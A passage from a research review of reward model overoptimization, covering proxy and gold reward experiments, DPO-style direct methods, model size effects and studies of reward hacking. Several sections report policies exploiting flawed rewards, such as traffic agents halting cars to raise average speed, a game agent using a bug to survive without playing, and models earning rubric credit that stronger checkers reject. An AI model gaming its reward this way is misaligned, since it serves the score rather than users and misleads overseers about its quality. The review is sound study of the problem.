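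Ensembles also didn't always match the benefit of size. In best-of-64 on summaries, responses chosen by five 770-million-parameter models with varied pretraining beat the starting policy 85.0% of the time, almost the same as 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. But with five 220-million-parameter models, the rate was only 72.1%, compared with 79.2% for one 770-million-parameter model. An ensemble is likely to be somewhat more accurate than its members on ordinary comparisons, so its advantage may not come entirely from better handling of unfamiliar responses.

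Some errors persisted under every kind of averaging. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the training comparisons were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble with varied pretraining, the policy wrote lists about half the time. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length. The ensemble's members all gave higher scores to these changes. Such errors probably come from what the members share, including the training comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from the training data.

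### Resemblance to the gold model

Gao and colleagues may have overestimated the effect of size if larger proxy reward models share more of the gold model's mistakes, such as overrating a confident tone.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' results for the 3-billion-parameter models, judges from the same pretraining run detected only about half as much overstatement as judges from other runs. For the two smaller sizes, they detected little more than a quarter as much. Gao and colleagues' gold model was a different size from its proxies, so it must have come from a different pretraining run and probably missed less.

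Separate pretraining runs don't completely remove the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models it was judging, so they also used PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on those comparisons. With PaLM 2 as the judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse.

A gold model from another family is a better check on the size effect. A larger GPT-3 proxy is obviously more like a GPT-3 gold model, but a larger proxy doesn't necessarily become more like a gold model from another family. The difference in values between the Llama and Gemma families, described earlier, generally grew with size.

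Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters from the Pythia family. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a separate project. To imitate annotator disagreement, they flipped 25% of the training labels in many experiments. Larger proxies still gave better gold reward after optimization, so resemblance between proxy and gold models from the same family can't fully explain the benefit of size.

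The same experiments help rule out the explanation that larger reward models do better only because chance in fine-tuning affects them less. Coste and colleagues built ensembles from reward models with identical pretraining, which differed only in the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final best-of-n result by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones, so part of a small reward model's weakness comes from chance in fine-tuning. But ensembles of 1.3-billion-parameter models still gave a worthwhile improvement, when they should have added little if that explanation were right.

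Coste and colleagues also noticed that PPO made slower progress against large reward models, so they doubled the training steps for the largest. With equal training steps, a large reward model could look more robust simply because the policy had not optimized as far against it, rather than because it had a better prior.

### A replication with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used proxies that differed much more from the gold model. The gold model was based on Llama, while the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the largest about one-eighteenth the size of the gold model. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats.

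For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any tested n. At all three sizes, this peak grew roughly linearly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fitted curve explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. On such a curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons occurs by about 10,000.

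The effect of extra data thus has a similar shape for proxies of different sizes, even with a gold model from another family. These fits don't measure the benefit of size, because each proxy size has its own constant and slope, so the fits can be equally good whether the larger proxy gains a lot or nothing. Peak gold reward is also a poor test for overoptimization, because it is the highest value reached whether gold reward has fallen by n = 8,192 or is still rising there.

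In this experiment, larger datasets also covered more prompts and gave the models more updates. Aouad and colleagues took 300 comparisons from each prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The models made one update for every 600 comparisons, so they made one update on the smallest dataset and 500 on the largest. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that extra updates alone add little, but that result may not apply to a model that has made only one.

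The proxies still shared a model family with the policy that wrote the responses, which was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the same size as the largest proxy. A proxy might therefore favor the same kinds of answers as the policy, even if it has little in common with the gold model. It is unclear whether this makes the proxy's errors easier or harder to exploit.

### Human comparisons without a gold model

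Human labels avoid an error shared by the proxy and gold models, but researchers still need a way to judge the optimized policy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They optimized policies against a model trained on one half (the train model) and scored them with a model trained on the other (the test model). A gap between the two models' scores suggests that the policy has exploited errors peculiar to the train model.

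The scores agreed at first and then diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In one set of runs, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples. The researchers concluded that reward models become less robust at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring responses in the comparisons. To address it, they collected new comparisons from the improved policies about once a week and retrained the reward models.

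They also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Part of their evidence is that the measured difference in quality between small and large policies was bigger with larger test models. But this evidence is about how reward models evaluate policies, and a model that evaluates them well can still be easy to exploit. The researchers also shifted the scores to a common average without putting them on a common scale. A more confident model's scores are further apart, so they could show bigger differences without ranking the policies any better.

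A comparison between their two sets of experiments is more convincing. They trained policies of seven sizes against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set, and against reward models of the policies' own sizes in the other. Within the second set, policy size and reward-model size rise together, so their effects can't be separated. But small policies of the same size can be compared across the two sets, where one was trained against a large reward model and the other against a small one. Those trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter test model.

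That judge may have favoured the large reward model, which was the same size as the judge and had similar pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that the train and test models may share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same criticism and say the shared pretraining data may have hidden some of the exploitation.

Several details of the setup also limit the result. The Anthropic researchers capped responses at 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, in these experiments, so a policy had little chance to exploit a preference for long answers. Most of their comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, so small policies' answers were unfamiliar to every reward model. Some of the smaller training runs became unstable and had to stop early.

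For a later policy, the researchers did ask people to compare versions from different stages of training. The reward model predicted considerably more improvement than people reported. Some of this gap arose because the prompts used in training differed from the conversations people had with the policy. So even with human judges, a gap between predicted and actual improvement may not all come from exploitation.

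### Unfamiliar data and diminishing returns

Lian and colleagues tested how well video reward models generalize, using human labels rather than a gold model or a related judge. They trained models of 1, 8 and 14 billion parameters on human pass-or-fail labels, then tested them on held-out videos like those in the training set and on videos from other companies' generators. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model got right.

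| What the model judged | Test videos | 1B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism and deformities | Familiar | 76.3 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Physical realism and deformities | Unfamiliar | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Match to the text prompt | Familiar | 77.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Match to the text prompt | Unfamiliar | 58.5 | 63.5 | 65.3 |

Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose more on unfamiliar videos than on familiar ones. Accuracy at matching videos to prompts rose by 5.0 points on unfamiliar videos and 1.5 on familiar ones. The step from 8 to 14 billion parameters is more informative about priors, because accuracy at matching videos to prompts fell by 0.2 points on familiar videos but rose by 1.8 on unfamiliar ones. The larger model generalized better without being more accurate on familiar videos, as the prior explanation predicts.

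The 1.8-point gain is a small effect on a single task. On physical realism, the same step added only 0.3 points on unfamiliar videos. Changing which of the 14-billion-parameter model's layers fed into its score moved that accuracy by nearly a point, so such choices could account for part of the 1.8-point gain.

Lian and colleagues emphasize the diminishing returns beyond 8 billion parameters. Some of this is because the increase in size is smaller, since going from 1 to 8 billion is three doublings and going from 8 to 14 billion is less than one. On unfamiliar videos, the gain per doubling shrank from about 1.3 points to 0.3 for physical realism but grew from about 1.7 to 2.3 for matching videos to prompts. On familiar videos, accuracy stopped improving on both tasks.

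They suspect that the 8-billion-parameter model already had enough capacity and that the 14-billion one needed more data. On unfamiliar videos, the larger model also scored good and bad videos closer together, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. If data was the bottleneck, the benefit of size depends on collecting more comparisons too. In the earlier study of generative reward models, size also helped less consistently when the models reasoned before judging.

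Scoring unfamiliar videos is still an easier test for a reward model than being optimized against. The other generators had not trained against these reward models, so their videos had not been selected for scoring errors. The Anthropic researchers wrote one deliberately misleading answer, a polished explanation of American elections with subtle mistakes, and found that their reward models strongly preferred it to an honest admission of ignorance. The reward models had trained only on model-written text, so this human-written answer was probably unlike anything in their training data. Strong optimization would push a policy toward such answers.

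A cleaner test would give a small reward model enough extra comparisons to match a large one's validation loss, then optimize equally hard against both and have people judge the results. If the large model still held up better, the reason could not be that it was better at ordinary comparisons or that it resembled the judge. Gao and colleagues came closest to this design, and their weak evidence suggested no difference. But they tested only n = 1,000, and their gold model was related to the proxies.

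## Overoptimization in direct preference methods

The experiments described so far optimized a policy against a separate reward model. Direct preference methods instead train the policy on the preference comparisons. The policy's answers still improve at first and later get worse, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. These methods therefore provide more evidence on how model size affects overoptimization, but they make it harder to tell whether the size of the policy or of the reward model matters.

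### Training without a separate reward model

The best-known of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula given earlier for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy, which many papers write as π_ref. The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that have become more probable since training began and negative for those that have become less probable. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the difference in implicit reward is the margin:

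m = β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)]

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues write the losses of three direct methods as the average of a function g(m) over the comparisons, where only g differs between methods.

| Method | g(m) | When the margin exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−m) | The loss keeps falling, more and more slowly |
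| Identity preference optimization (IPO) | (m − 1)² | The loss rises again |
| Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss stays at zero |

The DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models, with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score.

In these formulas β is the weight of the KL penalty. It is unrelated to the β in the curves of Gao and colleagues, which sets how strongly gold reward bends downwards. A smaller β takes the policy further from its starting point. For a margin of 1, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, with β = 0.5, and by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, with β = 0.1.

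The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so responses that are not worth imitating can still be useful. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes a case in which further training to imitate another model's answers made a policy worse, but training it to prefer those same answers over even worse ones helped.

Direct methods also lack an independent proxy reward. The implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. It therefore rises as the policy moves away, whether or not the answers improve, so the proxy–gold gap would be of little use. Researchers instead look for the point where answer quality stops rising and starts to fall.

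### Three sizes of policy

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They first taught each model to write summaries by imitation, then applied each direct method at seven values of β, for one pass through the comparisons. Instead of gold reward, they measured win rate, the share of 256 posts for which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset. With that sample size, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring settings could be due to chance.

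For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, and the model performed much worse than the other two. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's win rate fell less, and with IPO it fell little or not at all. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers.

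Under weak penalties, most runs of the largest model reached their highest win rate after about a quarter of a pass through the data, or some 23,000 comparisons. The win rate then fell as KL continued to rise. The decline began before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so repeated data cannot be the cause.

The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted the win rates, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, which they used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they cannot show which of the two formulas is right.

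IPO's advantage may come from its loss. Its inventors argued that DPO does not enforce the KL penalty effectively because DPO's loss always favours a wider margin. IPO did end at lower KL than DPO for the same β. SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss stops falling at a margin of 1. One possible reason is that IPO's loss penalises a margin that has grown too wide, while SLiC's does not.

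### Why the size effect is hard to interpret

In a direct method, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model. A larger network may generalize better from the comparisons, but it also starts out writing better summaries. Gao and colleagues could enlarge the reward model alone, but that experiment is impossible with a direct method.

The 1-billion-parameter model also moved much further from its starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than the larger models did at the same β. Comparing model sizes at a single β therefore means comparing models that were optimized by different amounts. Plotting win rate against KL helps, but each size has its own starting policy, so the same KL may not represent the same amount of change across sizes.

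Because win rate cannot exceed 100%, equal gains in reward bring smaller and smaller gains in win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a policy that leads its opponent by 0, 1, 2 and 3 points of reward wins 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of comparisons. This effect can flatten a win-rate curve but is unlikely to make it fall.

GPT-4 has the advantage of coming from a different family than the Pythia models, but human annotators supplied the training labels. If GPT-4 and the annotators judge summaries by different criteria, a policy could match the annotators' preferences better while its GPT-4 scores fall.

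Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided this mismatch in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using one 11-billion-parameter gold model both to label the comparisons and to judge the results. They trained policies with IPO offline and online. The offline version learned from a fixed set of comparisons, as in the Pythia experiments. The online version repeatedly sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and used a separate proxy model to label which was better. On four datasets, both versions improved and then declined. The online version generally did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak.

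They then enlarged the policy from 770 million to 3 billion parameters. The peak was higher but came at a similar KL, as Gao and colleagues had found when they enlarged only the policy. For the online version, Tang and colleagues give the natural explanation that the unchanged proxy model was the bottleneck. This cannot explain the offline result, because offline IPO has no separate proxy model and enlarging the policy also enlarges the implicit reward model. If larger implicit reward models are more robust, the offline peak should have moved to a higher KL.

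This is evidence against a general size effect in direct methods, but it is not decisive. Tang and colleagues' two models differed in size by a factor of about four, compared with seven across the Pythia models, and they warn that KL is not comparable between their two sizes. Their offline runs also lasted up to 20,000 steps, while the Pythia runs lasted only one pass through the data, or about 700 steps at a batch size of 128. The largest Pythia model might therefore have declined under IPO if training had continued.

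### Responses that the comparisons leave open

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the decline occurs because many different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Their example has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C.

Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. The DPO loss for the two comparisons is

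log(1 + e^−m) + log(1 + e^m)

where m is the margin of A over B. The loss is lowest at m = 0, when the trained policy also gives A and B equal probability. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfy this condition, and so do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). In the limit, so do (0, 0, 1), a policy that always gives the response nobody judged. The loss does not distinguish between them.

The problem can arise even without contradictory preferences, though these are common in real data. If the only comparison favours A over B, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. Policies that give A, B and a third response probabilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.9) then have the same loss, because A is four times as probable as B in both.

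The example shows what the comparisons permit, but training may not produce it. With the contradictory pair, the policy starts at the lowest possible loss, so training on both comparisons together would not change it. If the policy were a table with a separate adjustable score for each response, comparisons of A and B would never change the score of C. In a neural network, all responses share parameters, so an update based on A and B also changes the score of C. The prior must determine the direction of that change because the data do not.

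A small experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows that probability can move this way. They trained a recurrent network to choose three actions in a row from three options each, which makes 27 possible sequences. The network learned from three demonstrations and a single comparison. Under all three direct methods, it moved a substantial share of its probability to sequences that were not in the training data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy and varied results, as one would expect if the data don't determine the outcome. However, a single comparison is extremely little data, and real training sets constrain a policy much more.

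Language models show a related pattern, in which even the preferred responses become less probable during training. Tang and colleagues found this in all their runs, most strongly in the offline ones. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the comparisons. This is not harmful in itself, since win rates in the Pythia experiments rose at first as the preferred responses lost probability, and fell only later. To improve on its data, a policy has to produce new responses, and the comparisons provide little guidance about which ones to produce.

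Comparisons of A and B don't determine a separate reward model's score for C either. But in reinforcement learning, the policy samples C and the reward model scores it before the policy learns to write it more often. In an offline direct method, C can become more probable without any model or person evaluating it.

### Length as a trace of the prior

If the prior decides what happens to unseen responses, it would help to measure which features the prior favours. The closest thing to a direct measurement is a regression by Rafailov and colleagues on summaries that the trained policies wrote for new posts:

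log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = γ · length(y) + error

The left side is the implicit reward divided by β. The researchers recorded R², the share of its variation that length explains. A high R² means length alone largely predicts which summaries training has made more probable.

Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. All three trained on the same comparisons, so the difference comes from how each model generalizes. This matches the good-priors explanation, which predicts that larger models rely less on a crude rule that happens to fit the data.

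At every size, length also explained more when the KL budget was smaller. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simpler features, whether its size or its KL budget sets the limit. The KL pattern strengthens the comparison between sizes, because the smallest model relied on length the most even though it moved furthest in KL at a given β, which should have reduced that reliance.

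The bias toward length is most visible under a tight KL budget, which seems to conflict with a simple version of the weakness explanation. If restraint worked by keeping the policy away from the flaws in its objective, the bias should be least visible there. The two can be reconciled because R² measures the share of the implicit reward's variance that length explains, and this share can fall while the amount grows. Suppose the variance is 1 under a tight budget and length explains 50% of it, while under a loose budget the variance is 10 and length explains 20%. The variance due to length then grows from 0.5 to 2. A tightly restrained policy could therefore exploit length less in total while changing little else.

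On this reading, a policy learns simple features before complicated ones, and constraining it only limits how much it relies on the simple ones.

Reliance on length cannot fully explain the decline, because models rely on length most under tight KL budgets, where win rates have not yet fallen. Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. This changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but the model still overoptimized, perhaps more than without the correction. Other features must also have contributed, and the regression does not identify them.

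The measure is also flawed because longer responses tend to have larger log ratios, even if training has taught the model nothing about length. This happens because a response's log probability is a sum over its tokens (the words and word fragments a model generates one at a time). This effect could raise R² at every model size, but it is less likely to explain why the smallest model stands out, unless that model's summaries also varied more in length.

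### Accurate implicit rewards and poor answers

Researchers can test an implicit reward like any reward model, by checking how often it ranks the preferred response higher. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this accuracy and win rate. They found a weak positive relation for IPO, but only because larger models were both more accurate and better at writing summaries. Among models of the same size, neither accuracy nor training loss predicted quality.

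This does not necessarily contradict the earlier weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that validation loss predicts robustness. They compared separate reward models at the same n, whereas the Pythia comparison included policies at many distances from their starting points. If accuracy keeps rising during training while quality rises and then falls, the two will correlate weakly overall, even if a more accurate model would be better at any given distance.

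Ranking two responses is also a different skill from writing a good one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but never produced a correct route when asked to write one. Tang and colleagues found the reverse in their online policies, which ranked the original comparisons no better than chance but wrote better responses than the offline policies.

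Razin and colleagues also tested the prior more cleanly than comparing model sizes can. They trained pairs of reward models from the same language model, using the same preference data and the same loss. One model in each pair computed its score with an extra output layer, as ordinary reward models do, and the other used the implicit reward. The table gives the average accuracy of each type across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on general chat comparisons.

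| Test comparisons | Separate output layer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward models did worse than the models with an output layer on familiar material and on rewordings of it. In a simpler experiment, the preferred responses expressed agreement with a statement. The implicit reward models ranked all the original responses correctly but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs. The models with an output layer ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly.

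Razin and colleagues explain the difference by how each score changes during training. The output layer computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for two responses with the same meaning. The implicit reward, by contrast, depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "I agree" can lower the probability of "That is right", because the probabilities of all possible first tokens must sum to one.

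The two models in each pair had the same data, loss, size and pretraining, so the difference between them is strong evidence that a model's built-in biases affect how it generalizes from a set of comparisons. It does not show that one bias is better everywhere, since the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code. The comparison also did not include policies optimized against either kind of model, so any effect on overoptimization is an inference.

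### Newer models and attempts to remove the decline

Larger models also overoptimize. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO's win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly for all four base models tested, three with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not help, because it selected a checkpoint that was worse than the best one. These runs made several passes with a higher learning rate than the Pythia runs, so they do not show whether the turning point moves with model size.

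In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested more model sizes. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters at many combinations of learning rate and β. Across all sizes, the rank correlation between low validation loss and performance on a set of chat benchmarks was only 0.18. At 0.6 billion parameters, the combination with the lowest loss performed worst on those benchmarks. This extends the earlier finding about accuracy to newer models.

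Bad settings could also leave the model worse than it started, as happened at 4 billion parameters. DPO improved on the starting model at that size by 176 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, but the worst settings scored about 295 points below the best. Mahadik and colleagues did not plot quality against KL, so these failures may include unstable training as well as overoptimization.

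Their results also bear on the Pythia experiments, which used a single learning rate for all sizes. In the Qwen3 models, the best learning rate generally fell as size increased, although it rose between the two smallest. If Pythia models behave similarly, the shared rate would have been relatively high for the largest model, so it probably does not explain why that model declined least.

To prevent the decline, Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) changed the method. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, they argue that the KL penalty is too weak, and they add a chi-squared divergence penalty through a one-line change to DPO. If a policy raises the probability of a strange response from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. The new penalty therefore strongly discourages the policy from making originally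 rare responses much more likely. Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well.

Barla and colleagues note that this guarantee assumes the compared responses came from the starting policy, which is often false in practice. Their method divides the comparisons into subsets and trains a copy of the policy on each. To write an answer, it takes the lowest probability that any copy gives each next token and rescales these minimums to add up to 1. Suppose two copies give three tokens probabilities of (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). The combined probabilities are about (0.77, 0.15, 0.08), so the third token, which only one copy gave a high probability, becomes unlikely to be chosen.

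With two or three copies, the win rate rose and then levelled off instead of dropping as DPO's had. At its best, the method beat the starting model 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the chi-squared method. Using more copies than necessary made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each copy learned from fewer comparisons.

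All the copies share one pretrained network, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the improvement. The copies differ mainly in which comparisons they were trained on, and the method discards whatever they disagree about. Barla and colleagues also tried an exact version that rejects whole answers when the copies disagree, and the share of answers it accepted fell towards zero with more training. Small disagreements multiply over a long answer, but this decline suggests that policies trained on different parts of the same data drift apart as optimization continues.

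Some of the stability could come from weaker optimization, so the levelling-off does not prove that the method has removed the underlying errors. Each copy trains on only a half or a third of the data in each pass, so it makes fewer updates than ordinary DPO, and taking the lowest probability also constrains the combined policy. Barla and colleagues plot win rate against passes through the data, not KL, so their comparison does not account for this difference.

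## What happens when the optimizer is made stronger

The weakness explanation predicts that overoptimization will worsen as optimizers improve, so the most direct test is to strengthen the optimizer while keeping the objective fixed. The curves described so far came from training for longer or drawing more samples. Researchers can also use a larger policy, a different search algorithm, or a policy capable enough to work out what earns reward. These changes have had quite different effects.

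### A larger policy against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Under the weakness explanation, the larger policy should have peaked earlier and shown a wider gap if it searched better. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

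In best-of-n, equal KL means equal n, so the larger policy was given the same amount of search as the smaller one. It only supplied different responses for the reward model to score. Reinforcement learning is a better test of optimizer strength because the policy learns from the reward. There, the larger policy moved more slowly, reaching a lower KL than the smaller policy after the same number of training steps.

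This is evidence against the simple forecast that larger policies will break a given reward model sooner. It only partly supports the good-priors explanation. The larger policy's better prior gave it a higher starting point, but the reward model still overstated its progress by about as much as it did for the smaller policy.

Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Tang and colleagues' similar result, described earlier, has the same limitation. Neither of Gao and colleagues' policies could deliberately manipulate a reward model, so the experiment could not detect an advantage that appears only in policies that can.

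In a newer experiment, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Three stronger models from different companies checked the same criteria but took no part in the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that all three stronger models rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies.

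The larger policies did better in other respects. All three policies reached similar rewards from GPT-4o-mini, but the stronger models gave the larger policies higher scores, so the larger policies ended with a smaller gap between the two. The stronger models' scores peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one. Step 400 was the largest policy's last checkpoint, so its true peak may be later. The peaks are shallow enough that chance could have shifted them, since the stronger models scored the checkpoint with the highest training reward at most 1.8% below the best one.

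Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a more accurate checker made much more difference than changing the policy's size. When the researchers trained the smallest policy against the more accurate checker, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise.

### Agents without pretraining

Simulated environments provide the clearest evidence that stronger optimizers can do worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control traffic, set COVID restrictions, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

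| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward in larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Does not fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Falls abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Falls abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Falls abruptly |
| COVID | Gives too little weight to health | Does not fall |
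| COVID | Ignores political cost | Falls abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Does not fall |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Does not fall |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Falls without an abrupt change |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a highway. The goal is short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learn to merge, which slows the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks learn to stop their cars before the merge. The many cars already on the highway then don't have to slow down, so average speed rises, but the people in the stopped cars remain stuck. Pan and colleagues call sudden changes like this phase transitions, and argue that extrapolating from the behaviour of weaker agents would not predict them.

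Greater ability can also raise the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

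Pan and colleagues also strengthened the agents in three ways other than enlarging their networks. On the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it, though larger networks had not lowered it. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered true reward slightly, again with little change in proxy reward. Strengthening an optimizer in one way can therefore lower true reward even when strengthening it in another way does not.

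Pretraining may be the most important of several differences that could explain why larger policies did worse here but not in the language-model experiments. Pan and colleagues' networks learned each task from scratch, so a larger network had more capacity but no more knowledge of what people want. A larger language model has usually also learned more from its pretraining text. If good priors protect against flawed objectives, agents without pretraining should be the most vulnerable to them.

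The objectives also differed. Pan and colleagues wrote formulas that left out or misjudged something important, whereas Gao and colleagues used a reward model trained on comparisons. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at the same KL. Pan and colleagues compared trained agents regardless of how far each had moved, so some of the larger agents may have done worse because they had gone further past the same turning point.

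### Reward hacking in larger multimodal models

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simple, hand-written rewards to further train pretrained Qwen3-VL models, which take both images and text, at four sizes from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. Given an image and a question, the model had to answer if the request was harmless and refuse if it was risky.

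The study used three rewards. An outcome-only reward scored the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. An answer-aware reward also gave credit for keywords from a reference answer. An evidence-aware reward added a keyword check for things visible in the image and a penalty for invented details. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family judged the results but provided none of these rewards.

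Yao and colleagues report four measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained policy's responses that the judge classifies as reward hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, counted only among responses that earned a higher proxy reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt.
- The reward–oracle gap is the average change in the judge's score, on a scale from 0 to 10, between the starting model's response and the trained policy's. Despite its name, it does not involve the proxy reward, and a negative value means that responses got worse.
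- The worse rate is the share of prompts on which the judge gives the trained policy a lower score than the starting model.

The table shows the reward hacking rate on prompts that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

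Contrary to the simple weakness forecast, larger policies exploited each reward less, but even the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still did so. Under the outcome-only reward, increasing the size from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters lowered the hacking rate by less than a percentage point, and 54.9% of the largest policy's responses were worse than the starting model's. Its average score fell by 0.64 points, compared with 0.98 for the smallest policy. Under the answer-aware reward, the largest policy's average score rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its responses got worse.

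For the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter policies, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards, so responses that gained proxy reward were more likely than average to be hacks. Yao and colleagues conclude that training creates new failures. This is plausible, but the measure alone doesn't prove it, because a response can gain proxy reward even if the starting model's response was already a hack.

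The benefit of size fits the good-prior explanation, since larger pretrained models start out understanding images and requests better. But the researchers compared the policies after training rather than at equal distances from their starting points, so larger models may have exploited the rewards less partly because training changed them less.

### Different searches for the same reward

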